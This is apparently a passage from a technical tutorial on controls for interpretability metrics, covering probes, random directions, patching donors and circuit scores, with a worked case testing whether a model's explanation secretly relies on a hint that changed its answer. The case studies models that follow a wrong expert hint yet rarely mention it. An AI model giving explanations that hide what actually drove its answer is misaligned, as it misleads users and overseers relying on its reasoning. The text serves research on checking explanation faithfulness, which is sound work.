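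The evaluator then lists the nuisance factors. The copied activation comes from another run, so it may be inconsistent with the other activations in the run that receives it. It may also be much larger than the activation it replaced. If the evaluator tested every head and kept the one with the biggest effect, some of that effect is probably due to chance.

A good control keeps these factors and removes the letter. For example, the evaluator could copy the head's output from a run whose hint also names B, but in different words. That activation is just as foreign but contains nothing that favors C. The evaluator measures both effects on the same questions, with the same sampling settings and scoring. This control doesn't correct for luck in choosing the head, so the evaluator also repeats the measurement on questions that weren't used to choose it.

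Besides the specificity, the evaluator should report the real effect $\Delta(I_C)$, the control's effect $\Delta(I_0)$, and the share of the effect that the control reproduces:

$$\text{share reproduced} = \frac{\Delta(I_0)}{\Delta(I_C)}.$$

Real and control effects of 12 and 2 percentage points have the same specificity as effects of 60 and 50, but the control reproduces 17% of the real effect in the first case and 83% in the second. This share is only useful when the real effect is clearly different from zero and the control's effect has the same sign.

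Finally, the evaluator checks how closely the control matched the real test on each factor in the list. An exact match is often impossible, so the evaluator should report what differed and in which direction it could have biased the result.

The right control depends on what the metric reads or changes.

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it can leave unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Control task for a probe | The probe memorised its examples. | Other properties that go along with the one of interest |
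| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | The fitting method would produce a direction like this from any labels. | How strongly the output responds to the direction |
| Random direction of equal norm | Any push of this size would have the same effect. | Whether activations normally vary in that direction |
| Random direction matched to the activations' covariance | Any push along the model's usual patterns of variation would do. | How strongly the output responds to the direction |
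| Random components of the same number, layer and type | Any heads or weights in this part of the model would do. | How active the components are |
| Random features of the same number and layers in an attribution graph | Any features in these layers would do. | How active and influential the features are |
| Donor activation that differs only in the variable | The shift came from foreign text or a foreign activation. | Consequences of the variable, such as a changed answer |

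### Controls for probes

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to deal with probes that memorise. Suppose a probe learns to recover each word's part of speech from its activation. The activation usually reveals which word it belongs to, so a flexible probe could just memorise that "dog" is a noun. For the control task, the evaluator gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always get label 7. No grammatical rule explains these labels, so a probe can only predict them by memorising words. The gap in accuracy is the probe's *selectivity*:

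$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose two probes both reach 95% accuracy on parts of speech, but one gets 60% on the control task and the other 90%. Their selectivities are 35 and 5 points. The less selective probe could have reached 95% mostly by memorising, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar.

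In a hint experiment, the evaluator could give each hint sentence a random label and train a second probe to predict these labels. The same sentences have to appear in both the training and the test questions. Otherwise, even a probe that memorises the labels would score at chance on the control task and wrongly appear selective.

A different check is to shuffle the labels separately for each example. This leaves nothing to learn, even by memorising, so accuracy on new examples should fall to chance. If it stays above chance, the evaluation is faulty. For example, the evaluator may have used the test questions to pick the best of many layers.

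A result can be much stronger than those from shuffled labels and still depend little on the variable of interest. In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated which words each column of a model's weight matrices promotes or suppresses. They grouped columns with similar effects and measured how much of the original weights the group averages failed to reproduce. They ranked 48 models by this score, which gave a correlation of 0.904 with the models' ranking on standard benchmarks. When they shuffled the group labels 128 times, the correlation averaged 0.216, and no shuffle came close to 0.904.

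Cui and colleagues also grouped columns by their raw weights, without using the words, and got a correlation of 0.800. The 95% interval for the difference between the two methods ran from −0.023 to 0.311, so the words may add nothing. Grouping by raw weights is a better control than shuffling for a claim about words, because it removes little besides the word information, while shuffling destroys every kind of structure in the groups.

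### Random directions and the size of an edit

When an evaluator adds a vector to an activation, the obvious control is a random vector of the same length. Srivastav (2026) used this control in *Steering the Language Axis* to test directions that separate English from Chinese in two small models. When Qwen 3.5-2B was steered along such a direction at layer 18, 99.4% of the characters in its replies to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors. However, random vectors also changed the language somewhat in the late layers of Llama 3.2 1B, so a control result from one model or layer doesn't carry over to another.

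Equal length is enough to equalise the edits when the evaluator adds a vector, but not when they remove a direction. Let $x$ be an activation minus its average value, and $d$ a direction of length 1. Removing $d$ gives

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d, \qquad \lVert x' - x \rVert = |x \cdot d|.$$

So the edit magnitude depends on how much of the activation happens to lie along $d$.

In this example with invented numbers, $x = (8, 1, 4)$ has length 9, and the evaluator suspects that the direction $u = (1,0,0)$ carries the hint. The controls use $v = (0,1,0)$ and $w = (0,0,1)$. All three directions have length 1. The last column gives the fall in the probability of the hinted answer, in percentage points.

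| Edit | New activation | Distance moved | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove $u$ | (0, 1, 4) | 8 | 30 |
| Remove $v$ | (8, 0, 4) | 1 | 3 |
| Push 8 units along $v$ | (8, −7, 4) | 8 | 21 |
| Remove half of $u$ | (4, 1, 4) | 4 | 18 |
| Remove $w$ | (8, 1, 0) | 4 | 6 |

If the evaluator compares removing $u$ with removing $v$, the specificity is 30 − 3 = 27 points and the control reproduces 10% of the effect. This result is less convincing than it looks, because the control barely changed the activation. Pushing along $v$ until the activation has moved 8 units reduces the specificity to 9 points and raises the share reproduced to 70%. That control may be too harsh, because the resulting value of −7 may never occur on ordinary prompts and could simply have broken the model.

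Shrinking the real edit is fairer here. Removing half of $u$ and removing all of $w$ both move the activation 4 units, and neither pushes it past its average. The specificity is 12 points, and the control reproduces a third of the effect. The evaluator couldn't have matched the full 8-unit edit this way, because only $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.1$ units of the activation lie outside $u$.

In a real model, a random direction usually behaves like $v$. The activations in Srivastav's models contain 2,048 numbers, and an activation's component along a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 2%, of the activation's length. An evaluator who removes a direction should therefore calculate the edit magnitude on every prompt, for both the real edit and the control. Srivastav divides this magnitude by the length of the original activation, which makes edits at different layers easier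 to compare.

Even when the edits are equal in magnitude, a random direction can be an easy control to beat. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun et al., 2026) tested whether models can report changes to their own activations. Each model was shown ten labelled words, with a concept vector added to the activation at one of them, and had to name the changed position or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the models named the right position in 54.5% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 44.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66.0% for Gemma 3 12B. With random vectors of equal norm, accuracy in all three models stayed below the 10% expected from guessing among the positions.

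This is good evidence that the size of the change doesn't explain the models' success. In another control, Zou and colleagues put the concept's name in the prompt and left the activations unchanged. Accuracy was also low, which ruled out the words themselves as the explanation.

The comparison with random directions still favours the concept vectors in one respect. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, and kept only the 300 concepts with the highest accuracy in a calibration round. They used new candidate words for the final test, but the concepts had already proved easy to locate, so the gap between concepts and random directions partly reflects selection. A stricter control would put many random directions through a calibration round and test only the most successful ones.

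Concept vectors also come from differences between real activations, so they tend to lie along directions in which activations normally vary. A uniformly random direction spreads its length over every direction, including many that the model hardly uses. To match this factor, the evaluator can estimate the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary in each direction, and draw

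$$r = \Sigma^{1/2} g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent random numbers from a normal distribution. The evaluator then rescales $r$ to the required length.

Scrambling the labels is a simple way to get nearly the same thing. Suppose the real direction is the average activation on prompts with a hint minus the average on prompts without one. If the evaluator randomly assigns the prompts to the two groups, the difference between the averages has covariance of about $\Sigma(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. It therefore varies in the same pattern as the activations but has no systematic connection with the hint. The difference will be small when the groups are large, so it needs rescaling too.

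Cui and colleagues compared their concept directions with random directions given the same covariance treatment and norm, to check whether the concept directions act strongly on a few words instead of weakly on many. On average, the concept directions were more concentrated than the random ones in all 21 models they tested. For the value matrices in attention, this held in only 19 models. The result shows that the concept directions have unusual structure, but not that they represent the concepts they are named after.

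### Random heads, weights and features

If a metric selects parts of a model, the control should select other parts of the same kind. Zou and colleagues used a search to find 32 attention heads that influence whether the model reports a changed position at all. Replacing these heads' outputs changed the reports more than replacing the outputs of random sets of 32 heads from the same layers.

In the Llama model, this search covered four layers with 32 heads each. Unless the researchers excluded the selected heads, a random set of 32 from those 128 would contain about eight of them. The control would then produce some of the real effect, so the measured specificity would be too low. Underestimating specificity is safer than overestimating it, but in a small experiment it can make a real effect look like a failure.

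Cui and colleagues built a more closely matched control for edits to a model's weights. For example, to stop a model from naming astronomy as William Herschel's field, they picked the weight columns most associated with astronomy and removed the part of each column that points towards astronomy. Other edits pushed the model towards a different answer, such as biology.

Each real edit was paired with a control edit that changed the same number of other columns in the same matrix, with lengths that ranked within 5% of the originals where possible. The control edit changed these columns in a random direction and was rescaled to the size of the real edit. Pairs whose sizes still differed by more than 2.5% were discarded. On average, the real edits succeeded 30.82% of the time and the controls 3.13%. The specificity, which is the difference between these rates, is therefore 27.69 points, and the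 control reproduces about 10% of the effect.

Each real edit had only one random control. Cui and colleagues caution that one control doesn't show how much the result would vary with other random draws. For a single concept in a single model, the difference could easily be due to chance. The overall gap is harder to attribute to chance because it averages over 21 models and ten concepts.

The cause of the gap is less clear, because the control changed both the columns and the direction. The real edits may have worked because they used the right columns, the right direction, or both. An evaluator could find out by testing a random direction in the original columns and the original direction in random columns. It would also help to test the direction for an unrelated concept. The method chooses directions that the output is sensitive to, so a random direction is likely to have less effect than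 the direction for any concept, even an unrelated one.

The scoring can also favour the real edit. An edit meant to remove an answer counted as a success if the model's continuation no longer contained that answer. In one such success, Qwen2.5-3B placed the Grand Mosque of Paris in "the 10th arrondissement of Paris, France" before the edit and wrote only "the 10th arrondissement" after it. The model left out the country, but there's no sign that it had lost the fact. A random edit that rarely changes the wording is less likely to produce an accidental success like this, even under the same scoring rule.

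Controls for dictionary features follow the same logic. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) took features of Gemma-2-2B from attribution graphs, the maps of feature connections that circuit tracing produces, and grouped them by concept. They tested the groups on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. To make the model answer "Austin" to a question about a city in another state, they suppressed that state's features and amplified those for Texas. This worked for 40 of the 49 other states, and for 38 when they used a human's grouping of the Texas features.

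Their random control used the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside all the concept groups, and it never produced "Austin". But matching the number of features doesn't make the edits equal in size. The size of each edit depends on how active the feature was, and randomly chosen features may be much less active than those in a concept group.

Birardi and Paulo therefore added a harder control. They ignored the concept groups and selected the most influential features in the graph until their total influence matched that of the real intervention. Intervening on these features produced "Austin" for at most 6 of the 49 states. This control is the more convincing of the two because it rules out the possibility that any set of influential features would have worked.

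They also searched for the amplification strength that worked best for both the concept groups and the controls. This matters because a search gives an intervention extra chances to succeed by luck. The random control features did better on some tasks than others. For questions about who founded a company, the concept groups changed the answer as intended in 41.7% of cases and the random features in 7.6%, so the control reproduced 18% of the effect.

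### Donors that differ only in the variable

For patching, the best control is a donor run that is identical except for the variable being tested. Zou and colleagues came very close to this because they changed the model's activations and left the text alone. When they copied a head's output from a changed run into an unchanged one, the two runs had no differences in wording that could affect the result.

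The researchers used this to separate two sets of heads. The 32 heads described above influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer seem to determine which position it reports. The researchers copied the first set from a donor run with a change at position $i$ and the later heads from a donor run with a change at another position, $j$. The models named $j$ in about 38% to 40% of trials, $i$ in only 3% to 5%, and each of the uninvolved positions in 1% to 4%. Both donor runs were equally foreign to the run receiving the heads and contained the same kind of change, so neither factor can explain why the models named $j$ more often than $i$.

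A hint experiment can't keep the text identical, because the hint is part of the text. The evaluator can still change only the hinted letter, and swap letters in both directions so that a general preference for one letter cancels out. But a run with a hint for C usually ends in the answer C, so the donor activation may carry the model's answer instead of the hint. The audit should list the model's answer as unmatched.

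### Auditing a faithfulness test

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than VERITAS, applies several of these controls to its own chain-of-thought metric. The metric tests whether a model relies on the same internal features with and without its chain of thought. The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after reasoning, and a sparse autoencoder identifies the features active at the answer in each run. The researchers then remove the shared features from the direct run and measure how much the answer's probability falls. They treat a larger fall as evidence of a more faithful chain.

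They compared this fall with the fall from removing features that were active only in the direct run. In one control they aimed to remove an equal number of these unshared features, and in another they aimed for an equal total edit magnitude. They also compared it with the fall from removing the most active features, whether or not the two runs shared them. The table gives the average falls on LogiQA, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the fall in the equal-size control divided by the real effect.

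| Model | Shared features | Equal number, unshared | Equal size, unshared | Most active features | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.145 | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.156 | 45% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.512 | 0.178 | 0.110 | 0.530 | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.642 | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.678 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.197 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.222 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.356 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.378 | 15% |

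Wang and colleagues describe the control effects as close to zero. That's reasonable for the Gemma models but not for Llama, where the equal-size control reproduced 45% to 62% of the effect, depending on the dataset.

The audit also gives reason to doubt that the controls matched the real edit. On LogiQA, Llama had an average of 13.4 shared features and 4.2 that were active only in the direct run. There were usually too few unshared features to remove an equal number, and removing them all probably wouldn't have matched the edit's magnitude either. The other four models also had fewer unshared than shared features on this dataset. If the controls removed only the features available, they were smaller than the real edit, and the shares in the table are too low.

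It's also unclear whether the features matter because they are shared. Removing the most active features lowered the probability slightly more than removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the shared features are nearly as powerful as the strongest possible choice. But the shared features may matter only because they tend to be very active. To separate these explanations, the evaluator would need to compare shared and unshared features that are equally active.

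In another test, Wang and colleagues kept the shared features and removed everything else. They measured how much of the answer's probability survived:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{zero}}}{p_{\text{base}} - p_{\text{zero}}},$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability with the original activation, $p_{\text{kept}}$ with only the chosen features, and $p_{\text{zero}}$ with the activation set to zero. The shared features had an average recovery of 1.05, compared with 0.45 for random sets of the same size, with 20 random sets for each question.

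That average combines very different results across models. On LogiQA, recovery for Qwen3 8B was 1.15 with the shared features and 0.08 with random ones, while for Llama it was 1.02 and 0.92. The researchers drew the random sets from all the features active in the direct run, including the shared ones. About three quarters of a typical random set for Llama on LogiQA would therefore have consisted of shared features, which makes the small gap hard to interpret. For Qwen3 8B the overlap was about 61%, and the random sets still recovered little, so the result for that model is stronger than the comparison suggests.

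The task's format is another nuisance factor, since some features may be active on every multiple-choice question regardless of content. Wang and colleagues repeated the ablation, excluding features that appeared in the shared set for more than 90% of questions. On LogiQA, the ablation kept its full effect for both Qwen models, but only 49% of it for Gemma 2 9B and 30% for Llama. Most of Llama's score on this dataset therefore seems to depend on features that have little to do with the particular question.

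They also checked whether the shared features only encoded the answer's letter. To find letter features, they gave the model each letter on its own. Leaving these features out of the ablation hardly changed the effect. This rules out features that respond to reading a "B" as the explanation, but the model may use different features when it is about to write one. A better check would look for features that are active just before the model answers B across many unrelated questions.

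An evaluator who runs out of unshared features can shrink the real edit, as in the example with three directions. For Llama on LogiQA, the evaluator would remove four randomly chosen shared features and compare the result with removing four unshared features that are about equally active. Both effects would be smaller than the published ones and would need more questions to measure, but the two edits would be the same size.

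## A worked case: does an explanation use the hint that changed the answer?

A model that follows a hint and never mentions it may still have used the hint to write its explanation. In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence of this inside four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three standard kinds of internal evidence seemed at first to support it, but the corresponding controls cast doubt on all three.

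### The experiment

The questions are 2,116 multiple-choice items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Each prompt starts with a sentence reporting that a domain expert chose option X, which is always wrong. Eftekharizadeh also ran every question without the hint and took the difference:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer } X \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{answer } X \mid \text{no hint}).$$

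The subtraction matters because the models chose X about 22% of the time anyway. The effect was 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. Eftekharizadeh later added Llama-3.2-1B, for which the effect was only 29.7 points.

The explanation then comes from a separate prompt, which contains the question with its hint, the answer X, and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The explanations credited the expert in 6.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and in under 2% for the other models. A search of 8,464 explanations found eight mentions that the automatic count had missed. Seven of these were cut off at the 48-token limit just before naming the expert, so a longer limit might have revealed more.

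For comparison, Eftekharizadeh changed the hint to name another wrong option, X′, but kept X as the answer to be explained. A change in the explanation therefore can't come from a change in the answer. But this means the model sometimes has to justify an answer it didn't choose.

### Freezing the choices before the test

An evaluator who can keep changing the layer, the method or the pass mark will probably find a favourable result eventually. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for testing, and fixed the controls and pass marks before reading any test results. Eftekharizadeh then ran one test analysis per model, on a sample of 200 to 500 questions.

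The Llama-3.2-1B results show why this helps. On the selection questions, erasing the hint's direction (an edit explained below) moved the explanation as predicted, with a 95% interval above zero. On the test questions, the estimate changed sign and the interval included zero.

Readers cannot check the order of events, because the preprint links to neither the protocol nor the code. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement, a public record with full version history. For each model in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), the researchers locked the predictions, numerical pass marks and test data together before the test run. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) includes a digital fingerprint of its plan, which lets readers confirm that a copy of the plan is unaltered. They cannot confirm that the plan came before the data, because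 the only record of when the researchers froze it is in their private repository.

### Do a few components carry the hint?

In component attribution, the evaluator checks whether a few of the model's components account for most of the hint's effect. In earlier work with a different type of hint, the top 24 of 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91% of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components from the same layers and of the same types. The ratio for the explanation was 2.42, which could suggest that a small circuit carries the hint for the explanation too.

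Eftekharizadeh then checked two requirements on separate questions. The top components had to recover at least twice as much as the random ones, but they recovered 1.85 times as much. The effect had to be at least twice its standard deviation, but it was 0.57 times its standard deviation. Since the top components still did better than random ones, the failure mostly shows that the hint's effect on the explanation was too small and variable to locate.

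Even a ratio above 2 would not have shown that these components carry the hinted letter. Eftekharizadeh's framework requires comparison components that are equally important for writing text in general, but the study matched them only by layer and type.

### Do activations carry the hint into the explanation?

Eftekharizadeh next copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. To measure the effect, let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the first token of the explanation, $p_{X'}$ the probabilities when the hint names X′ instead, and $p^*$ the probabilities after the edit. With $u = \log p_{X'} - \log p$, the effect is

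$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_w \left(p^*(w) - p(w)\right)u(w)}{\sum_w \left(p_{X'}(w) - p(w)\right)u(w)},$$

where $w$ runs over the vocabulary. A value of 1 means that the edit moved the probabilities as far as switching the hint did, and 0 means that it didn't move them in that direction at all.

Activations from a run with the original hint gave 0.194, which looks like a fifth of the hint's influence passing into the explanation. But activations from a run with a hint for X′ gave 0.189. Eftekharizadeh separates the part that both donors share, $G$, from the part that depends on the letter, $C$. For these two results,

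$$G = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2} = 0.1915, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2} = -0.0025.$$

Almost all the movement was the same whichever letter the donor's hint named, because the comparison prompt was constructed incorrectly. Deleting the hint had shortened the prompt, so copying activations by position put those from the hint's words onto words of the question.

Eftekharizadeh corrected this by replacing the hint with a neutral sentence of the same length. The shared part fell to −0.005 (interval −0.050 to 0.035), and the letter-specific part was −0.001 (interval −0.020 to 0.011). The interval for the shared part includes zero, although the preprint describes that part as clearly nonzero. A fake hint recommending a nonexistent option Z gives better evidence that a donor can have an effect unrelated to the letter. Its shared part was −0.053, with an interval that excluded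 zero, and its letter-specific part was only 0.001.

All these figures come from 40 development questions for Qwen3-1.7B, because the study's rules ended this line of work at the development stage. They rule out a large letter-specific effect, but an effect of up to about 2% of a hint switch is still possible. This upper limit is roughly seven times the largest effect found in any of the study's test analyses.

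### Can the evaluator recover the hint and then remove it?

The study's main method looks for the hinted letter in the residual stream at the last token before the answer. It treats the activation for question $i$ and hinted letter $c$ as a part due to the question, a part due to the letter, and a remainder:

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}.$$

Subtracting the two runs of the same question removes $\alpha_i$ and leaves $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$ plus noise. Fitting these differences over many questions estimates each letter's part, which gives a direction for any pair of letters. An earlier version that used one direction for all pairs failed in development, where 20 questions already contained 14 different pairs.

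On questions left out of the fit, the estimated letter parts accounted for 94% to 97% of the squared size of the differences ($R^2$). The intervention was made at the layer with the highest $R^2$ on development questions, which was layer 2 or 3 in every model. This rule keeps the evaluator from picking a layer because an edit happened to work there. But it favours early layers, where the letter is still close to its original form, and the explanation may depend on later layers.

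A high $R^2$ is also a poor measure of how much the hint matters. Llama-3.2-1B followed the hint far less often than Llama-3.2-3B, yet their $R^2$ scores were nearly equal, at 0.941 and 0.955. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen and Gemma models. At the end of chains of thought that didn't mention a hint, probes recovered the hinted option with over 86% accuracy, and accuracy stayed high even when the answer didn't follow the hint.

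To test whether the explanation uses the letter, Eftekharizadeh edited the activation in two ways, either erasing its component along the direction or replacing that component with its value from the run with the hint for X′. As controls, Eftekharizadeh made the same edits along a random direction matched to the activations' covariance and along a direction fitted to the same activation differences after scrambling the letter labels.

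### The decision rule

The random choices in the controls used three seeds, so two edits and two controls gave 12 comparisons per model. With $\theta$ as the hint direction's effect and $\theta_0$ as the control's, a pass required three things at once:

- The 95% interval for $\theta$ excludes zero.
- The upper end of the 95% interval for $|\theta_0|/|\theta|$ is below 0.50.
- The 95% interval for $\theta_0$ lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

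The 0.50 limit means the control can reproduce no more than half of the effect, even allowing for sampling error. Another evaluator could reasonably choose 0.30. When the hint direction has no clear effect, the ratio means little, and Eftekharizadeh doesn't count it as a further failure.

Every comparison for every model met the ±0.10 limit, which is about 36 times the largest hint effect in the test results.

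The written rule applies to one control at a time, but the verdicts imply that a direction had to beat both controls. Otherwise Llama-3.2-3B would have passed in one seed, where its direction beat only the covariance-matched one.

The table gives the hint direction's effects as percentages of the effect of switching the hint, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | $R^2$ | Erasing | Replacing | Verdict |
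|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.938 | 0.00 (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) | Fail: no clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.972 | −0.001 (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012 (0.001 to 0.022) | Fail: tiny effect |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.955 | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | Fail: scrambled labels reproduce most of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.941 | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047 (0.020 to 0.075) | Pass on replacing |

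### Llama-3.2-3B and the scrambled labels

Llama-3.2-3B had the most convincing effect. Erasing the hint direction moved the explanation's first-token probabilities by 0.28% of the change caused by switching the hint, whereas erasing covariance-matched random directions moved them slightly the other way. The difference was clearly above zero in all three seeds, even though the edits to the random directions were about 1.9 times as large. An evaluator who used only this control could have reported that the explanation uses the hint.

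The scrambled-label directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Their edits were about as large as the real ones, with median ratios of 0.83 to 1.04, so edit magnitude doesn't explain the result. The hint direction still had a small advantage, of 0.07% to 0.11% of a hint switch, and its interval excluded zero in two of the three seeds. The model failed because the control reproduced too much of the effect.

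The scrambled directions may still have contained information about the hint. Suppose there were only two letters. The difference between a question's two runs would then be roughly $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, depending on which letter came first. Scrambling the labels gives these differences random signs, so their average is usually a short vector, but with an $R^2$ of 0.95 it would still point mostly along $\delta$ or $-\delta$. Rescaling it to length 1 would nearly restore the real hint direction or its opposite. Erasing either one is the same edit, so the control could reproduce almost the whole effect even if the explanation used the letter.

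With more letters the overlap should be smaller, but the scrambled directions would still come mostly from differences between hinted letters. The preprint doesn't report how closely the scrambled directions align with the real ones. If they align closely, the 61% to 76% figure overstates how much of the effect is unrelated to the hint.

Scrambling also adds letter pairs to the fitted data, because each question gets its own relabelling. The Llama-3.2-3B training sets contained a median of 181 different pairs after scrambling, compared with 46 to 50 before. Eftekharizadeh checked that the scrambled data were still enough to identify every direction the test needed, but nobody knows whether the extra pairs made the control's effect larger or smaller. Eftekharizadeh also states elsewhere in the preprint that the hints used at most seven letters, which conflicts with these counts because seven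 letters form only 42 ordered pairs.

In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering vectors changed the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while vectors fitted to scrambled labels produced an average change near zero. That experiment added vectors instead of erasing directions, so the effects of control vectors pointing in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. An evaluator who erases directions should report the overlap between those fitted to real labels and those fitted to scrambled labels, and should also try a control with the letter information removed.

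### The one pass

Llama-3.2-1B passed the replacement test in all three seeds and against both controls. The effect was only 0.047% of the effect of switching the hint, but the scrambled directions reproduced 16% to 23% of it and the covariance-matched directions reproduced 1% to 4%.

However, the edits along the scrambled directions were only 36% to 39% as large as those along the hint direction, and the edits along the covariance-matched directions were only about 8% as large. This is largely because the replacement edit moves an activation by however much the two runs differ along a direction, and the hint direction was fitted to those differences.

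If effects grow in proportion to edit size, enlarging the scrambled directions' edits to match the real edit would raise their share from 16–23% to roughly 42–65%, and the model might then have failed the 0.50 limit. Effects may not scale this way, so this calculation doesn't overturn the pass. Shrinking the real edit to match the controls would be a fairer test. Eftekharizadeh left the verdict as a pass and didn't rerun the comparison.

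### Why passes and failures count differently

Eftekharizadeh treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient for claiming that the explanation uses the hint. The claim also needs edits of comparable size and a comparison that changes only the hinted letter. A failure means only that the claim is "not established". The explanation could still use the hint through another direction, a nonlinear code, several positions at once, or components that the study didn't test.

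Suppose a weak test passes 10% of the time when the explanation uses the hint and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the explanation uses the hint should move to 67% after a pass, because $0.10/(0.10+0.05) = 0.67$. After a failure, they should move only to 49%, because $0.90/(0.90+0.95) = 0.49$. Even several failures would be weak evidence that the explanation ignores the hint.

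In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change its answer. They then patched activations at many layers and tokens. Patches that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in a version of the model whose other behaviour wasn't held steady during training.

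This suggests that training can make an explanation share more of the answer's computation. But both prompts in each patching experiment contained the same hint, so the patches couldn't have carried a different hinted letter. Some of the correlation may also come from activations that matter for any output. The finding doesn't show whether an ordinary explanation uses the hint.

### Agreement with the answer

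The answer under discussion is always X, so a hint for X agrees with it and a hint for X′ contradicts it. An edit that moves the explanation towards its X′ version may therefore carry information about the hinted letter, or only about the expert's disagreement. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that the design can't distinguish these two possibilities.

An evaluator could separate them by keeping X as the answer and switching between hints for two other options, both of which contradict X. But then the hint wouldn't have caused the answer being explained. The evaluator could run both comparisons and check whether an edit tracks the letter in each.

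The forced answers add to the problem. Llama-3.2-1B did not follow the hint on 1,005 of the 2,116 questions, and the analysis pools these with the questions on which it did. If the test sample was similar, nearly half of the explanations behind the study's only pass were for an answer that the model hadn't chosen.

### Could the edits have worked at all?

The hint stays in the explanation prompt, so the model can still get the letter from the hint's words when it processes later tokens. Erasing the letter at one other token might therefore make little difference, even if the explanation depends heavily on the hint. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), patching two whole spans of tokens recovered only 16.2% of a prompt change's effect in one model and 19.3% in another. An edit along one direction at one token should probably do much less.

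The written explanations almost never changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 text comparisons in one seed gave an effect of exactly zero. The written explanation was the primary outcome in the protocol, but Eftekharizadeh found before reading the test results that it was too coarse, and based the conclusions on the first-token probabilities instead. A deliberately large edit did change the text, which shows that the editing code worked but not that the smaller edits were strong enough to reveal a real dependence.

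A *positive control*, an edit that should work if the method can detect anything, would help here. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of robot-control models, includes one alongside 20 random directions of equal size. The researchers steered along a direction that encodes the target's location to test whether any edit at the chosen token could affect the robot's turn. *RolloutFaith* (2026) describes a related check for models that simulate visual environments, in which a reference edit is shrunk to the size of the edit under test. In one case the shrunken edit did little while the full-size one worked, so size was the main problem. In another, the shrunken edit still helped while the tested edit did harm, so the tested direction was wrong.

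A good positive control for the hint experiment would replace the activations at the hint's words with those from the X′ run. If this moved the explanation most of the way towards its X′ version while the edit at the last token had almost no effect, the model would probably be retrieving the hint from the prompt again when generating the explanation, instead of using what remained at the last token when it answered.

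## Checking whether the score survives other reasonable choices

A white-box score can be better than its matched control and still depend on choices that have little to do with the model, such as whether the evaluator replaces an activation with zero or with an average. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the measurement with other reasonable choices. The best evidence on how much these choices matter comes from research on circuits, where the circuit is the explanation and its faithfulness is how well it reproduces the whole model's behaviour.

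### The circuit score

To score a circuit, an evaluator needs a pair of prompts. Suppose the "clean" prompt contains a hint for B and the "corrupted" prompt contains the same hint for C. Let $M$ be the model's raw score (its *logit*) for B minus its raw score for C. The evaluator runs the model on the clean prompt, but fixes everything outside the circuit at its values from the corrupted run, so that only the circuit can respond to the hint for B. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give the usual score:

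$$\text{circuit score} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 100% means that the circuit alone moves the answer as far as the full model does, and 0% means that the circuit doesn't move it at all. The three questions below use invented numbers.

| Question | Corrupted | Clean | Patched | Circuit score | Gap between patched and clean |
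|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 / 4 = 75% | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 5 / 4 = 125% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 500% | 0.4 |

On question 2, the circuit favours B more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the components left out of the circuit normally reduce the preference for B. The circuit is as far from the model's behaviour here as on question 1, although 125% may look like the better result.

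On question 3, the hint hardly affects the model, so the denominator is tiny. The circuit comes closer to the full model here than on the other two questions, yet it gets by far the worst score. If the clean value were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the score would rise to 1,000%.

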